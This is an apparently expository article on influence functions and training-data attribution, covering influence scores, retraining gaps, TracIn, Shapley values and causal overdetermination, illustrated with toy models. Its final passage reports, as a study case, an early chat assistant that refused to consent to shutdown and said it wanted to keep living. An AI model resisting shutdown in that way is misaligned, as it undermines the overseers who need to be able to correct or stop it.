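# Influence scores and the origin of a model's behaviour: which counterfactual question is answered

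## What an influence score measures and what asking for an origin means

Influence functions estimate how a trained model's behaviour depends on individual training examples. They belong to a field called data attribution. They come from robust statistics, where Hampel described them in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Researchers now use them to find mislabelled data, to choose training data, and to look for the training examples that contributed to a particular output of a language model.

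An influence score is a derivative taken on a trained model. It gives the rate at which a measured behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, with everything the model already contains left in place. Asking where a behaviour came from means asking about a time before the model had it, which a derivative taken afterwards doesn't cover by itself. People often say that an influence score shows where a behaviour came from, but for a neural network that description is loose and sometimes wrong.

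### Training, gradients and checkpoints

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ on a training example $z$ is a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired one. For a language model, the loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. Training lowers the average loss over all $N$ examples by using the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step computes it on a handful of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

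A checkpoint is the set of parameters saved at one moment in training. Developers usually train a language model in several rounds. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data chosen to make it answer in a certain way. The base model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning, and the tuned model is the model after it. Attributing a behaviour also requires a behaviour measure $M(\theta)$, a single number that represents the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a given answer.

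### The influence formula

Write $\bar L(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $N$ training examples. Suppose one example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and training runs to the new minimum:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)\,\big]$$

Finding $\theta_\epsilon$ directly would take a fresh training run for every example. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, derive the shortcut. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero. It has to remain zero as $\epsilon$ grows, so the parameters must shift by just enough to cancel the extra gradient from $z$. Differentiating that condition gives the shift per unit of weight, and multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour measure gives the influence score:

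$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{dM(\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla M(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained checkpoint and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example, $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, is the direction in which $z$ pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that pull into a displacement. The same pull moves the parameters only a little where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data hold them in place, but a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the behaviour measure converts the displacement into a change in behaviour. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, also splits the formula into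 a parameter change and the effect of that change.

The sign of the score depends on $M$. If $M$ is the log-probability of an answer, a positive score means that more weight on $z$ would make the answer more likely. Many papers instead take $M$ to be the loss on a test case, so a positive score marks a harmful example and a negative score a helpful one, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

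The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with one parameter, $\theta$. Let the data be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, let the loss on each be half its squared distance from $\theta$, and let the behaviour measure be $\theta$ itself. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, so the influence of each number is its value minus the mean: −2, −1, 0 and 3. Removing an example changes its weight by $-1/N$, here −1/4, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 will lower $\theta$ by 0.75, to 2.25. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate has the right sign and about the right size, but it isn't exact because the formula extrapolates linearly from the effect of a very small change in weight.

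Two other features of this example carry over to large models. The number 3 has an influence of zero, although it counted as much towards the mean as any other number. The four scores also add up to zero, because the gradients of the training examples cancel at a minimum of the loss, and so their influence scores cancel too. The scores therefore cannot be shares of the behaviour, which would add up to the whole. They show which way the behaviour would change if some examples were given more weight relative to others.

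The Hessian of a network with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, as Zhu and Cangelosi note, which is a huge computation for a real network. The Hessian may also have no usable inverse, because networks seldom stop exactly at a minimum and the loss can curve downward in some directions. Practitioners therefore replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation with no downward curvature, and the damping term $\lambda I$ adds a little positive curvature in every direction. For language models, a further approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and stores two small matrices per layer instead of one very large one. Computing $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla M$ once for a behaviour also saves work, because each training example then needs only a single dot product.

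### Leaving the curvature out

A cheaper family of scores drops the inverse Hessian altogether. If the model takes one training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$, its parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and to first order the behaviour measure changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla M(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient-similarity score is the dot product of two gradients. Some authors divide it by the lengths of both gradients to get a cosine, so that examples with large gradients do not dominate the ranking.

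A single checkpoint gives a single moment, so TracIn, a method from 2020, adds the scores up over training. In its practical form it runs over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of saved checkpoints, each with the learning rate $\eta_t$ then in force:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}} \eta_t\, \nabla M(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

If $M$ is the negative of a test loss, a large positive sum means that steps on $z$ tended to reduce that loss. The sum covers only a sample of the training history, because most steps have no saved checkpoint. Its terms can also cancel if $z$ helps at one checkpoint and harms at another.

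*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat gradient similarity as a rough version of the influence function. It describes any influence score by three choices: the behaviour measure, the intervention on the example (such as adding weight or removing it), and the hypothetical training process that follows. Gradient similarity assumes one training step, while the influence function assumes that training settles fully into the nearest new minimum. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether these choices matter using logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Because this model has a single best solution, they could compute each quantity accurately and keep approximation error out of the comparison. Changing one choice at a time still changed the rankings. Five training steps ranked the examples much as one step did,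 but the response with the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the one-step response. Measuring behaviour by the model's raw output for the correct class also ranked the examples quite differently from measuring it by the loss. Two scores can therefore disagree about which example matters most without either being wrong.

### Why retraining gives a different answer

The natural check on an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and comparing the result with the original model. The score and the retraining result agree closely for logistic regression with a regularisation penalty, but often disagree for neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded in 2020 that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates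 the disagreement into five components.

One gap comes from where retraining starts. The formula describes what happens near the checkpoint, so its natural counterpart is training that resumes from the checkpoint without $z$, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from the original random parameters. If the loss had one minimum, both would end in the same place, but a network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and where training ends depends on where it began. Bae and colleagues call this the warm-start gap. The damping term adds a proximity gap because it artificially keeps the hypothetical new model near the old one. A non-convergence gap arises because most training stops before the minimum, so a model that continues training without $z$ changes mainly because of the extra training rather than the absence of $z$. The rest is error in the ordinary sense, made up of linearisation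 error, from approximating a curved response with a straight line (the 2.25 in place of 2 above), and solver error, from computing the inverse only roughly.

To measure the pieces, Bae and colleagues first trained each network on the full data. They then deleted one random example at a time, twenty times in all, and ran every intermediate version of the problem. The size of a piece is the average distance between the outputs of neighbouring versions on the training data. Output scales differ between models, so their numbers below can be compared along a row but not down a column.

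| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnoses | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20 image classifier, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
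| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the networks, almost all of the disagreement is in the first three columns, which reflect differences between problems. The language model in the last row supports this result least. Its linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap, compared with thousandths in the image rows. It is also a very small model that trained for ten passes over its data. These are some reason for caution in applying the result to large language models, where nobody can run the full comparison.

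In the same paper, Bae and colleagues also isolated the effect of longer training. They continued training twice from the checkpoint, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two runs. On handwritten digits, the correlation between influence estimates and the measured change in test loss was 0.21 for the ordinary continued run without the example and 0.73 for the difference between the two runs, so a good part of the apparent failure came from the extra training.

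### The problem that influence functions solve

If the estimates track something other than retraining, one would like to know what. The answer from Bae and colleagues is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write $\theta^s$ for the checkpoint and $f(x,\theta)$ for the model's output on input $x$. In the sign convention used above, the PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, f(x_i,\theta^s)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

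(Bae and colleagues write the middle term with a minus sign, since they have removal in mind.)

The first term is a penalty on changed outputs. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance built from the loss. It is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds the straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

where $L_i(y)$ is the loss of output $y$ against the correct answer for example $i$. Working this out for half the squared error gives $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, and the correct answer has dropped out of the expression. The same happens with the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The first term thus amounts to training on the checkpoint's own predictions in place of the original labels. The second term is the reweighted example, the only place where anything new enters. The third is the damping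 term again, now as a penalty on moving the parameters away from the checkpoint.

When $\epsilon=0$, the middle term vanishes. The divergence cannot be negative, because the loss is convex in the output (it lies on or above each of its tangent lines), and it is zero when the outputs match the checkpoint's. The distance penalty is also zero at $\theta^s$ and positive everywhere else. The checkpoint therefore solves the problem whether or not its training had converged, which is why the PBRF suits half-trained networks. This also shows that an influence score takes the existing model as given, including everything it learned from every source. A nonzero score measures a change from that model under reweighting.

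Influence estimates track the PBRF far better than they track retraining. On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the estimated change in test loss with the change produced by retraining from scratch, retraining from the checkpoint and the PBRF. For the image classifier AlexNet, the correlations were −0.16, 0.51 and 0.99 respectively. For ResNet-20, they were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Agreement on the order of the examples was weaker in places, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for the small classifier LeNet. All of these figures are noisy because they rest on twenty deletions per model, but the gap between the PBRF and retraining is too wide for noise to explain.

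The scores do not predict the result of retraining, but Bae and colleagues argue that the common uses of influence functions do not require this. To demonstrate, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the examples by self-influence, which is each example's effect on its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% of the ranking found over 80% of the corrupted labels when the PBRF supplied the scores, and influence functions gave similar results. The argument seems right for that purpose. Someone looking for bad labels needs only a short list to check, and a wrong label stands out at the checkpoint because the model has difficulty fitting it. The argument does not extend to claims about the model's history, which have to explain how the checkpoint came to contain what it does.

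### Four questions that share one name

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson from this work that one should define the target quantity before discussing how well a method approximates it. A claim about influence has at least four possible targets.

| Question | What it asks | What stays fixed | How to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | What would a slightly different weight on this example do to this checkpoint? | The checkpoint, apart from the response to the new weight | Influence function, PBRF; gradient similarity for a single step |
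| Retraining | How would the finished model differ without the example? | The other data, the starting parameters and the training procedure | Leave-one-out or subset retraining |
| Comparison | Which examples account for the change since a chosen earlier model? | Everything in the earlier model | Scores summed along the path between the two models |
| Origin | Which data and which stage of training made the behaviour possible at all? | Only what the investigator can show to be irrelevant | Withholding kinds of data, testing earlier checkpoints |

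The reweighting and retraining questions differ in the same way that unlearning something now differs from never having learned it. Suppose a model learns from a document early in training that a certain notation stands for chemical structures. Thousands of later papers use the notation, and the model learns more from them because of that document. Lowering the document's weight at the finished checkpoint raises the loss on the document, while a penalty keeps the model's outputs on the later papers close to what they were. Retraining without the document would also change what the model learned from those papers. The distinction disappears in logistic regression, where there is only one minimum and the route to it doesn't affect the result, but in a neural network the result depends on the route.

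Retraining also has problems as a standard. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that its results vary with the randomness of training and that it tends to miss the effects examples have as a group. Because of the randomness, a single retraining run is weak evidence and several runs must be averaged, which is why Li and colleagues define influence as an expected difference. The second problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. If two identical documents are the only source of a fact and one is deleted, the model can still learn the fact from the other. Both documents therefore get an effect near zero, and neither is identified as a source.

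*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a curve fitted to a set of points, one of which, A, lies exactly on the curve. Removing A changes nothing, because the neighbouring points still produce the same curve, so leave-one-out assigns A no effect even on a test point right beside it. The influence function also gives zero, since for squared error the score is proportional to the gap between A's true value and the model's prediction, which is zero here. The number 3 in the earlier example is the same case. When a network fits an example perfectly, that example's influence score is zero, however much it contributed during training.

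Yang and colleagues address this by making the reference explicit. They start from a baseline dataset with the same inputs but uninformative labels, gradually change the labels into the real ones, and add up each example's effect along the way. These contributions sum to the whole difference between the baseline model and the final one, so each is a share of that difference, which an influence score is not. They also show that the influence function is the special case with a single step and, for squared error, a baseline in which every label equals the model's own prediction. Training on that baseline would return the same model, so an influence score's implicit reference model is the checkpoint itself. The method requires someone to choose a baseline, and how much credit each example gets depends on that choice.

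To test whether scores predict the results of retraining, researchers usually report the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance half of it each time, train a model on each subset and record the behaviour measure. They then add up the scores of the examples in each subset to get a predicted value. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements. It is 1 if the predictions put all the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. The LDS grew out of datamodels, which, as Barez and colleagues explain, are linear regressions fitted to many such retrained models to predict an output based on which examples were in the training data.

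The LDS removes examples in bulk, so it is a fairer test than leave-one-out for effects spread over many examples. It is also a harder test, since Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply with the share of data deleted. But whoever runs the LDS chooses its reference model. If every retraining run starts from the same pretrained model and only the fine-tuning data vary, a perfect LDS shows that the scores order the fine-tuning data correctly. The LDS could be perfect even if pretraining supplied nearly all of the behaviour.

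### Teaching and eliciting

Training data teach a behaviour if the model could not produce it before, and elicit it if the model already had the ability and the data lead it to use that ability. Suppose a base model was trained on a great deal of French and English text, and fine-tuning on a few hundred translated sentences makes it a reliable translator. Those sentences may well have the highest influence scores for a good translation, and retraining from the base model without them would confirm their influence, but the model had already learned French before fine-tuning.

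The influence formula and the gradient-similarity score do not distinguish an example that taught the model a new ability from one that elicited an ability it already had. Both measure how the behaviour responds to a change in the example's weight, and that response can be equally large in either case. Telling the two apart takes evidence about the earlier model. If the behaviour is translation, for instance, the evidence is whether the earlier model could already translate when prompted well, in one attempt out of a hundred, or after fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples. How hard to try is a matter of judgement, and the strength of a claim that a model "could not" do something depends on how thoroughly people tried to elicit it. In some cases the earlier model had part of the skill, and then it is useful to report how much it had and when that part appeared.

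## A two-parameter model in which each reference model credits different data

We can answer all of these questions exactly for a model with two parameters. The model below is a constructed example with convenient numbers, not a trained network. Its parameters are $u$ and $v$, and we measure its behaviour by their product, $B = uv$. We can think of $u$ as an ability and $v$ as the tendency to use it, so the behaviour is strong only when both are present.

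The loss on the pretraining data is $(u-2)^2/2$, which pulls $u$ towards 2 and does not affect $v$. The loss on the fine-tuning data is $(v-1)^2/2$, which pulls $v$ towards 1 and does not affect $u$. Training starts at $u=0$, $v=0.1$, and each stage runs until its loss is zero.

| Training | $u$ | $v$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the start) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pretraining only (the base model) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
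| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (the tuned model) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two stages change different parameters, so the finished model is the same whichever stage comes first. If two methods divide the credit for $B=2$ differently, their disagreement is not due to a difference in the finished model.

### The same data scored at three models

The gradient of $B$ is $(v, u)$. The pretraining loss has gradient $(u-2,\,0)$ and the fine-tuning loss has gradient $(0,\,v-1)$. To first order, a gradient step of size 1 on the pretraining loss therefore changes $B$ by $v(2-u)$, and one on the fine-tuning loss changes it by $u(1-v)$.

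| Reference model | Pretraining step | Fine-tuning step |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 0.2 | 0 |
| The base model | 0 | 1.8 |
| The tuned model | 0 | 0 |

At the start, fine-tuning has no effect because $u$ is zero, which keeps the product at zero whatever the value of $v$. At the base model, the pretraining data no longer produce a gradient, while a fine-tuning step raises $v$ by 0.9. Each unit of $v$ now adds 2 to the behaviour, but only because pretraining has already brought $u$ to 2. At the tuned model, the behaviour is 2, but both losses are at their minimum, so every score is zero, and influence functions also give zero. An investigator who had only the tuned model would therefore find no data with any influence on the behaviour.

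These numbers contain no approximation error. A step of size 1 takes a parameter exactly to its target, and $B$ is linear in each parameter separately, so each entry equals the true change in $B$ from training that model on those data. A more accurate estimator would therefore not change the disagreement between the rows.

### Removing data, adding data and averaging over orders

Retraining without the pretraining data gives $B=0$, a loss of 2.0. Retraining without the fine-tuning data gives $B=0.2$, a loss of 1.8. Together these losses come to 3.8, although the whole behaviour is only 2. Writing $\Delta u = 2$ and $\Delta v = 0.9$ for the changes that training makes shows why:

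$$B = (0+\Delta u)(0.1+\Delta v) = 0.1\,\Delta u + \Delta u\,\Delta v = 0.2 + 1.8$$

Pretraining alone supplies 0.2, fine-tuning alone supplies nothing, and the remaining 1.8 requires both. Removing either kind of data eliminates this joint part, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

Crediting each stage with the change that occurs while it runs avoids the double counting, but it gives the whole joint part to whichever stage comes last. If pretraining comes first, it gets 0.2 and fine-tuning gets 1.8. If fine-tuning comes first, it gets 0 and pretraining gets 2.0.

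The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit, averages over all orders. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, define it for a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples, where $U(S)$ is the measured result of training on the subset $S$:

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}\\ |S|=k-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big]$$

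With two players, pretraining gets 1.1, the average of 0.2 and 2.0, and fine-tuning gets 0.9, the average of 1.8 and 0. Each receives half of the joint part.

| Method | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the full data | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Order of training, pretraining first | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Order of training, fine-tuning first | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Shapley average | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

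Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, class Shapley scores as weighted marginal contributions, which measure the effect of adding an example to various subsets of the data and weight each subset. The other rows of the table also fit this description. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the subset that contains every other example, and credit by order of training puts it all on the subset of examples that came earlier.

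The argument for Shapley's weights is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms: data that never change the result get zero, interchangeable data get equal scores, scores for a sum of two measures are the sums of the separate scores, and all the scores add up to the total. These axioms are good reasons to use the weights for paying data owners fairly, but weaker reasons to read 1.1 as the part of the behaviour that came from pretraining, because that average gives half its weight to a training order that never happened, in which fine-tuning came before pretraining.

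Computing the average exactly takes a training run for every subset. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to draw random orders, add the data one by one, and treat the remaining contributions as zero once they become negligible. This works when each addition matters less than the one before. In the two-parameter model, the stage added later always matters more, so if fine-tuning came first, stopping after its contribution of 0 would miss the 2.0 from pretraining.

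### Influence scores over a whole training set add up to zero

At the tuned model every influence score was zero because the model fitted all its data perfectly. To get nonzero scores, we can replace the fine-tuning data with two examples whose targets are 0.8 and 1.2, and sum their losses, $(v-0.8)^2/2$ and $(v-1.2)^2/2$. The two gradients cancel at $v=1$, so the tuned model is the same as before and $B$ is still 2.

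At this model $B$ rises by 2 per unit of $v$, the curvature in $v$ is 2, and the gradients of the two examples are $0.2$ and $-0.2$. The influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}(0.8) = -2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.2 = -0.2, \qquad \mathcal{I}(1.2) = -2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-0.2) = +0.2$$

The pretraining data still score zero, so the total over the training set is zero, as it was for the four numbers in the one-parameter example. This holds for any model at a stationary point of its training loss. Give each example a weight $w_i$ and let $\theta(w)$ minimise $\sum_i w_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Multiplying every weight by the same number $c$ multiplies the whole objective by $c$, which doesn't move its minimum. The behaviour measure therefore stays constant as $c$ changes, and the chain rule gives, with all weights starting at 1,

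$$0 = \frac{d}{dc}\,M\big(\theta(c,\dots,c)\big)\Big|_{c=1} = \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial w_i} = \sum_i \mathcal{I}(z_i)$$

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), a statistics paper on how few dropped observations would overturn a result, states the same property for a broad class of estimators. The influence formula multiplies gradients that cancel, so damping or omitting the Hessian doesn't affect this property.

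If training stops early, the gradients no longer cancel, and the influence scores may not sum to zero. A penalty on the size of the parameters has the same effect unless one counts it as another item in the training set. The sum can also differ from zero for data that the last round of training did not use. For example, a fine-tuned network is usually no longer at a minimum of its pretraining loss. The two-parameter model avoids this only because its two stages use separate parameters.

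Scores that add up to zero cannot be shares of the behaviour. The example with target 0.8 has negative influence, even though training the base model on it alone would raise $B$ from 0.2 to 1.6. Its influence is negative because the reference model already has $v=1$, so putting more weight on a target of 0.8 lowers the behaviour relative to that model.

Removing the 1.2 example takes $v$ to 0.8 and $B$ to 1.6. The linear estimate is $2-0.2=1.8$, only half of the true drop. If the 1.2 example has weight $w$ and the other has weight 1, then

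$$B(w) = \frac{2\,(0.8+1.2\,w)}{1+w}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dw} = \frac{0.8}{(1+w)^2}$$

The slope is 0.2 at full weight and 0.8 at zero weight, but the estimate uses 0.2 over the whole range. The error is this large because the deletion removes half of the fine-tuning data. With fifty copies of each target, deleting one copy of the 1.2 example lowers $B$ by 0.00404, against an estimate of 0.004. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* reports a similar result for a simulated regression on 5,000 points, where the linear estimate was very good when the analyst dropped fewer than 2.5% of them.

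The same paper contains a real case in which an influence score predicts very well but would be absurd as a share of the estimate. A randomised trial with about 16,500 households estimated that access to microcredit changed household business profit by −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household's score predicted that dropping it would raise the estimate by 4.95, to about +0.4, and rerunning the regression without that household gave that result. If the score were read as a share, that one household would be responsible for more than the whole estimate.

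### TracIn's scores add up to the change since the start

TracIn has the additive property that influence scores lack. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal version in which every training step uses one example, and that example gets credit for whatever the step does to a test loss. With $M$ in place of the test loss, the steps add up to

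$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[M(\theta_{t+1})-M(\theta_t)\big] = M(\theta_T)-M(\theta_0)$$

since every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Replacing each bracket with its first-order estimate gives the sum of gradient dot products. The error of one step is of the order of the squared step size. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps but quarters each error, so in the limit of small steps the scores add up exactly. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes at individual steps. The version that uses only saved checkpoints satisfies the sum approximately, on the assumption that training visits each example once between checkpoints.

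*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, separates TracIn from methods that define influence by a change to the training set. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast, between a counterfactual measure and credit for what an example actually contributed during training. TracIn's implicit reference is the untrained model, so it answers the comparison question. For the original two-parameter model, it gives 0.2 to pretraining and 1.8 to fine-tuning. If the order of training is reversed, it gives 2.0 and 0. If small steps on the two kinds of data alternate throughout training, it gives 1.1 and 0.9. The last two values are the Shapley values, because $u$ and $v$ then approach their targets at the same rate and the path from start to finish is a straight line.

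The scores of single examples can still be unstable when their sum is not. Suppose each small fine-tuning step uses both the 0.8 and the 1.2 example, starting from the base model, and let $T$ be the sum of all the step sizes so far. In the small-step limit the two path sums are

$$0.9\,(1-e^{-2T}) - 0.4\,T \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\,(1-e^{-2T}) + 0.4\,T$$

The two examples' scores are about −0.3 and 2.1 at $T=3$, and −3.1 and 4.9 at $T=10$. Their total stays close to 1.8 and the model hardly moves in between, but the examples keep pulling it in opposite directions, so each accumulates credit or blame for a pull that the other cancels. Pruthi and colleagues write that checkpoints saved after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny by then. That is right if the model fits every example, but if examples conflict, only the total gradient becomes tiny, and each example's score depends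 on how long training ran.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues derive TracIn's first-order formula from the Shapley value. Retraining on subsets measures an example's average contribution to a training procedure, but they wanted its contribution to one particular trained model. So they apply the Shapley value within each step of the actual run, dividing the change in loss among the examples in that step's batch, and add up the results. In the two-parameter model each batch contains only one kind of data, so that kind receives the whole change in loss, and the totals are 0.2 and 1.8 instead of the 1.1 and 0.9 that retraining gives. Both calculations satisfy the Shapley axioms, but retraining starts each hypothetical run from the untrained model, while the per-step calculation starts from the model as it was at that step. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues tracked the pretraining of GPT-2, a small language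 model, general text contributed a relatively large amount early on whatever the test task, and text close to the task dominated later.

The effect a step has when it happens can also differ from the effect that removing it would have on the final model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which deletes an example from the one step that used it and repeats all later steps in their original order. The paper's approximation tracks the resulting change in the parameters through the rest of training and measures its effect on the final model. In the two-parameter model, pretraining moves $u$ by 2. TracIn scores that movement as 0.2 because $v=0.1$ when it happens, while trajectory-specific leave-one-out scores it as 2.0 because $v=1$ at the end of training.

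In most real training, the order of the examples also changes the finished model. Suppose fine-tuning starts from the base model and visits the 0.8 and 1.2 examples once each with step size 1/2. $B$ ends at 1.65 if the 1.2 example comes last and at 1.45 if it comes first. Deleting the 1.2 example lowers $B$ by 0.75 if it came last but only by 0.55 if it came first, because the later step on the 0.8 example undoes half of the displacement. Wang, Song and colleagues point out that influence functions cannot express such differences, because they depend only on the final checkpoint and give identical copies of an example the same score wherever training used them. In their experiment with the language model Pythia-410M, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end.

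### Redundant data and overdetermination

Suppose now that there are two pretraining sets, P and Q, each with the loss $(u-2)^2/2$, and that the single fine-tuning target is again 1. Either set is enough to bring $u$ to 2, so removing either one leaves $B$ at 2, while removing both takes it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each set zero, as with the duplicated documents in the previous section, and influence functions do too because the tuned model fits both sets perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues use such copies as an argument for TracIn, which gives P the full 0.2 if training on P finishes before training on Q begins, and gives each set 0.1 if training alternates between them in small steps.

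Shapley averaging over the three sets gives 0.4 to P, 0.4 to Q and 1.2 to fine-tuning. Adding a set that doesn't change the finished model reduces the pretraining total from 1.1 to 0.8. Fine-tuning gets the joint 1.8 in every order except those where it comes before all the pretraining sets, and the share of such orders shrinks as copies are added. With $n$ interchangeable pretraining sets, fine-tuning's score is $1.8\,n/(n+1)$. If thousands of web documents each sufficed for an ability, nearly all of the joint credit would go to the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuning would achieve nothing without at least one of them.

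In the philosophy of causation, an effect with more than one sufficient cause is overdetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. This is the leave-one-out test for single events. Lewis also counted an event as a cause if a chain of such dependences links it to the effect. His theory can therefore handle a case in which one assassin shoots and a second, who would otherwise have fired, holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. Once her bullet is in the air, the death depends on the bullet, which depends on her shot, so her shot is a cause of the death.

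The chain doesn't help with P and Q. Even if training on P comes first, $u$ would still reach 2 without P, because training on Q would raise it afterwards. Lewis thought people have no clear judgements to test a theory against when two processes both reach the effect and neither stops the other.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) consider a similar case, in which fire A burns down a house shortly before fire B would have. They allow the test to be run under a contingency, such as fire B being absent, and whether the house burns down then depends on fire A. For the training data, this means leaving out Q first and then removing P as well, which lowers $B$ from 2 to 0. But running the test with fire A absent would make fire B a cause too, so Halpern and Pearl allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the causal processes actually at work.

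If there is no such asymmetry, the definitions differ on what counts as a cause. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) discusses two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. If one match is enough to start the fire, stopping one arsonist does not save the forest, so neither counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. According to *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), each of two sufficient sources of a fire is a cause under the original definition but only part of a cause under the modified one, because both would have to change to prevent the fire. The modified definition seems better suited to training data because it corresponds to removing P and Q together, which an investigator can do. Calling every near-copy a full cause would also give no way to rank them.

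If the forest burns only when both matches fall, all these definitions count each match as a cause. Most of $B$ likewise requires both pretraining and fine-tuning. Their removal effects can add up to more than the total without contradiction, because a cause need not have a separate share of the effect.

Halpern and Pearl also hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a model of the situation, which includes a choice of what to treat as background. An investigator of a forest fire usually takes the oxygen and the dry wood for granted and asks about the match. Scoring fine-tuning data at the base model likewise takes $u=2$ for granted. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence an advantage because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model of the situation is better. For training data, that means arguing over which earlier model to take as given before computing a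 score.

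## An assistant that objects to being shut down, scored at its pretrained model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) faced this choice about using an earlier model in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, where they applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million. Many of the answers they examined came from an early chat assistant built by Anthropic. In one exchange, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue for as long as possible.

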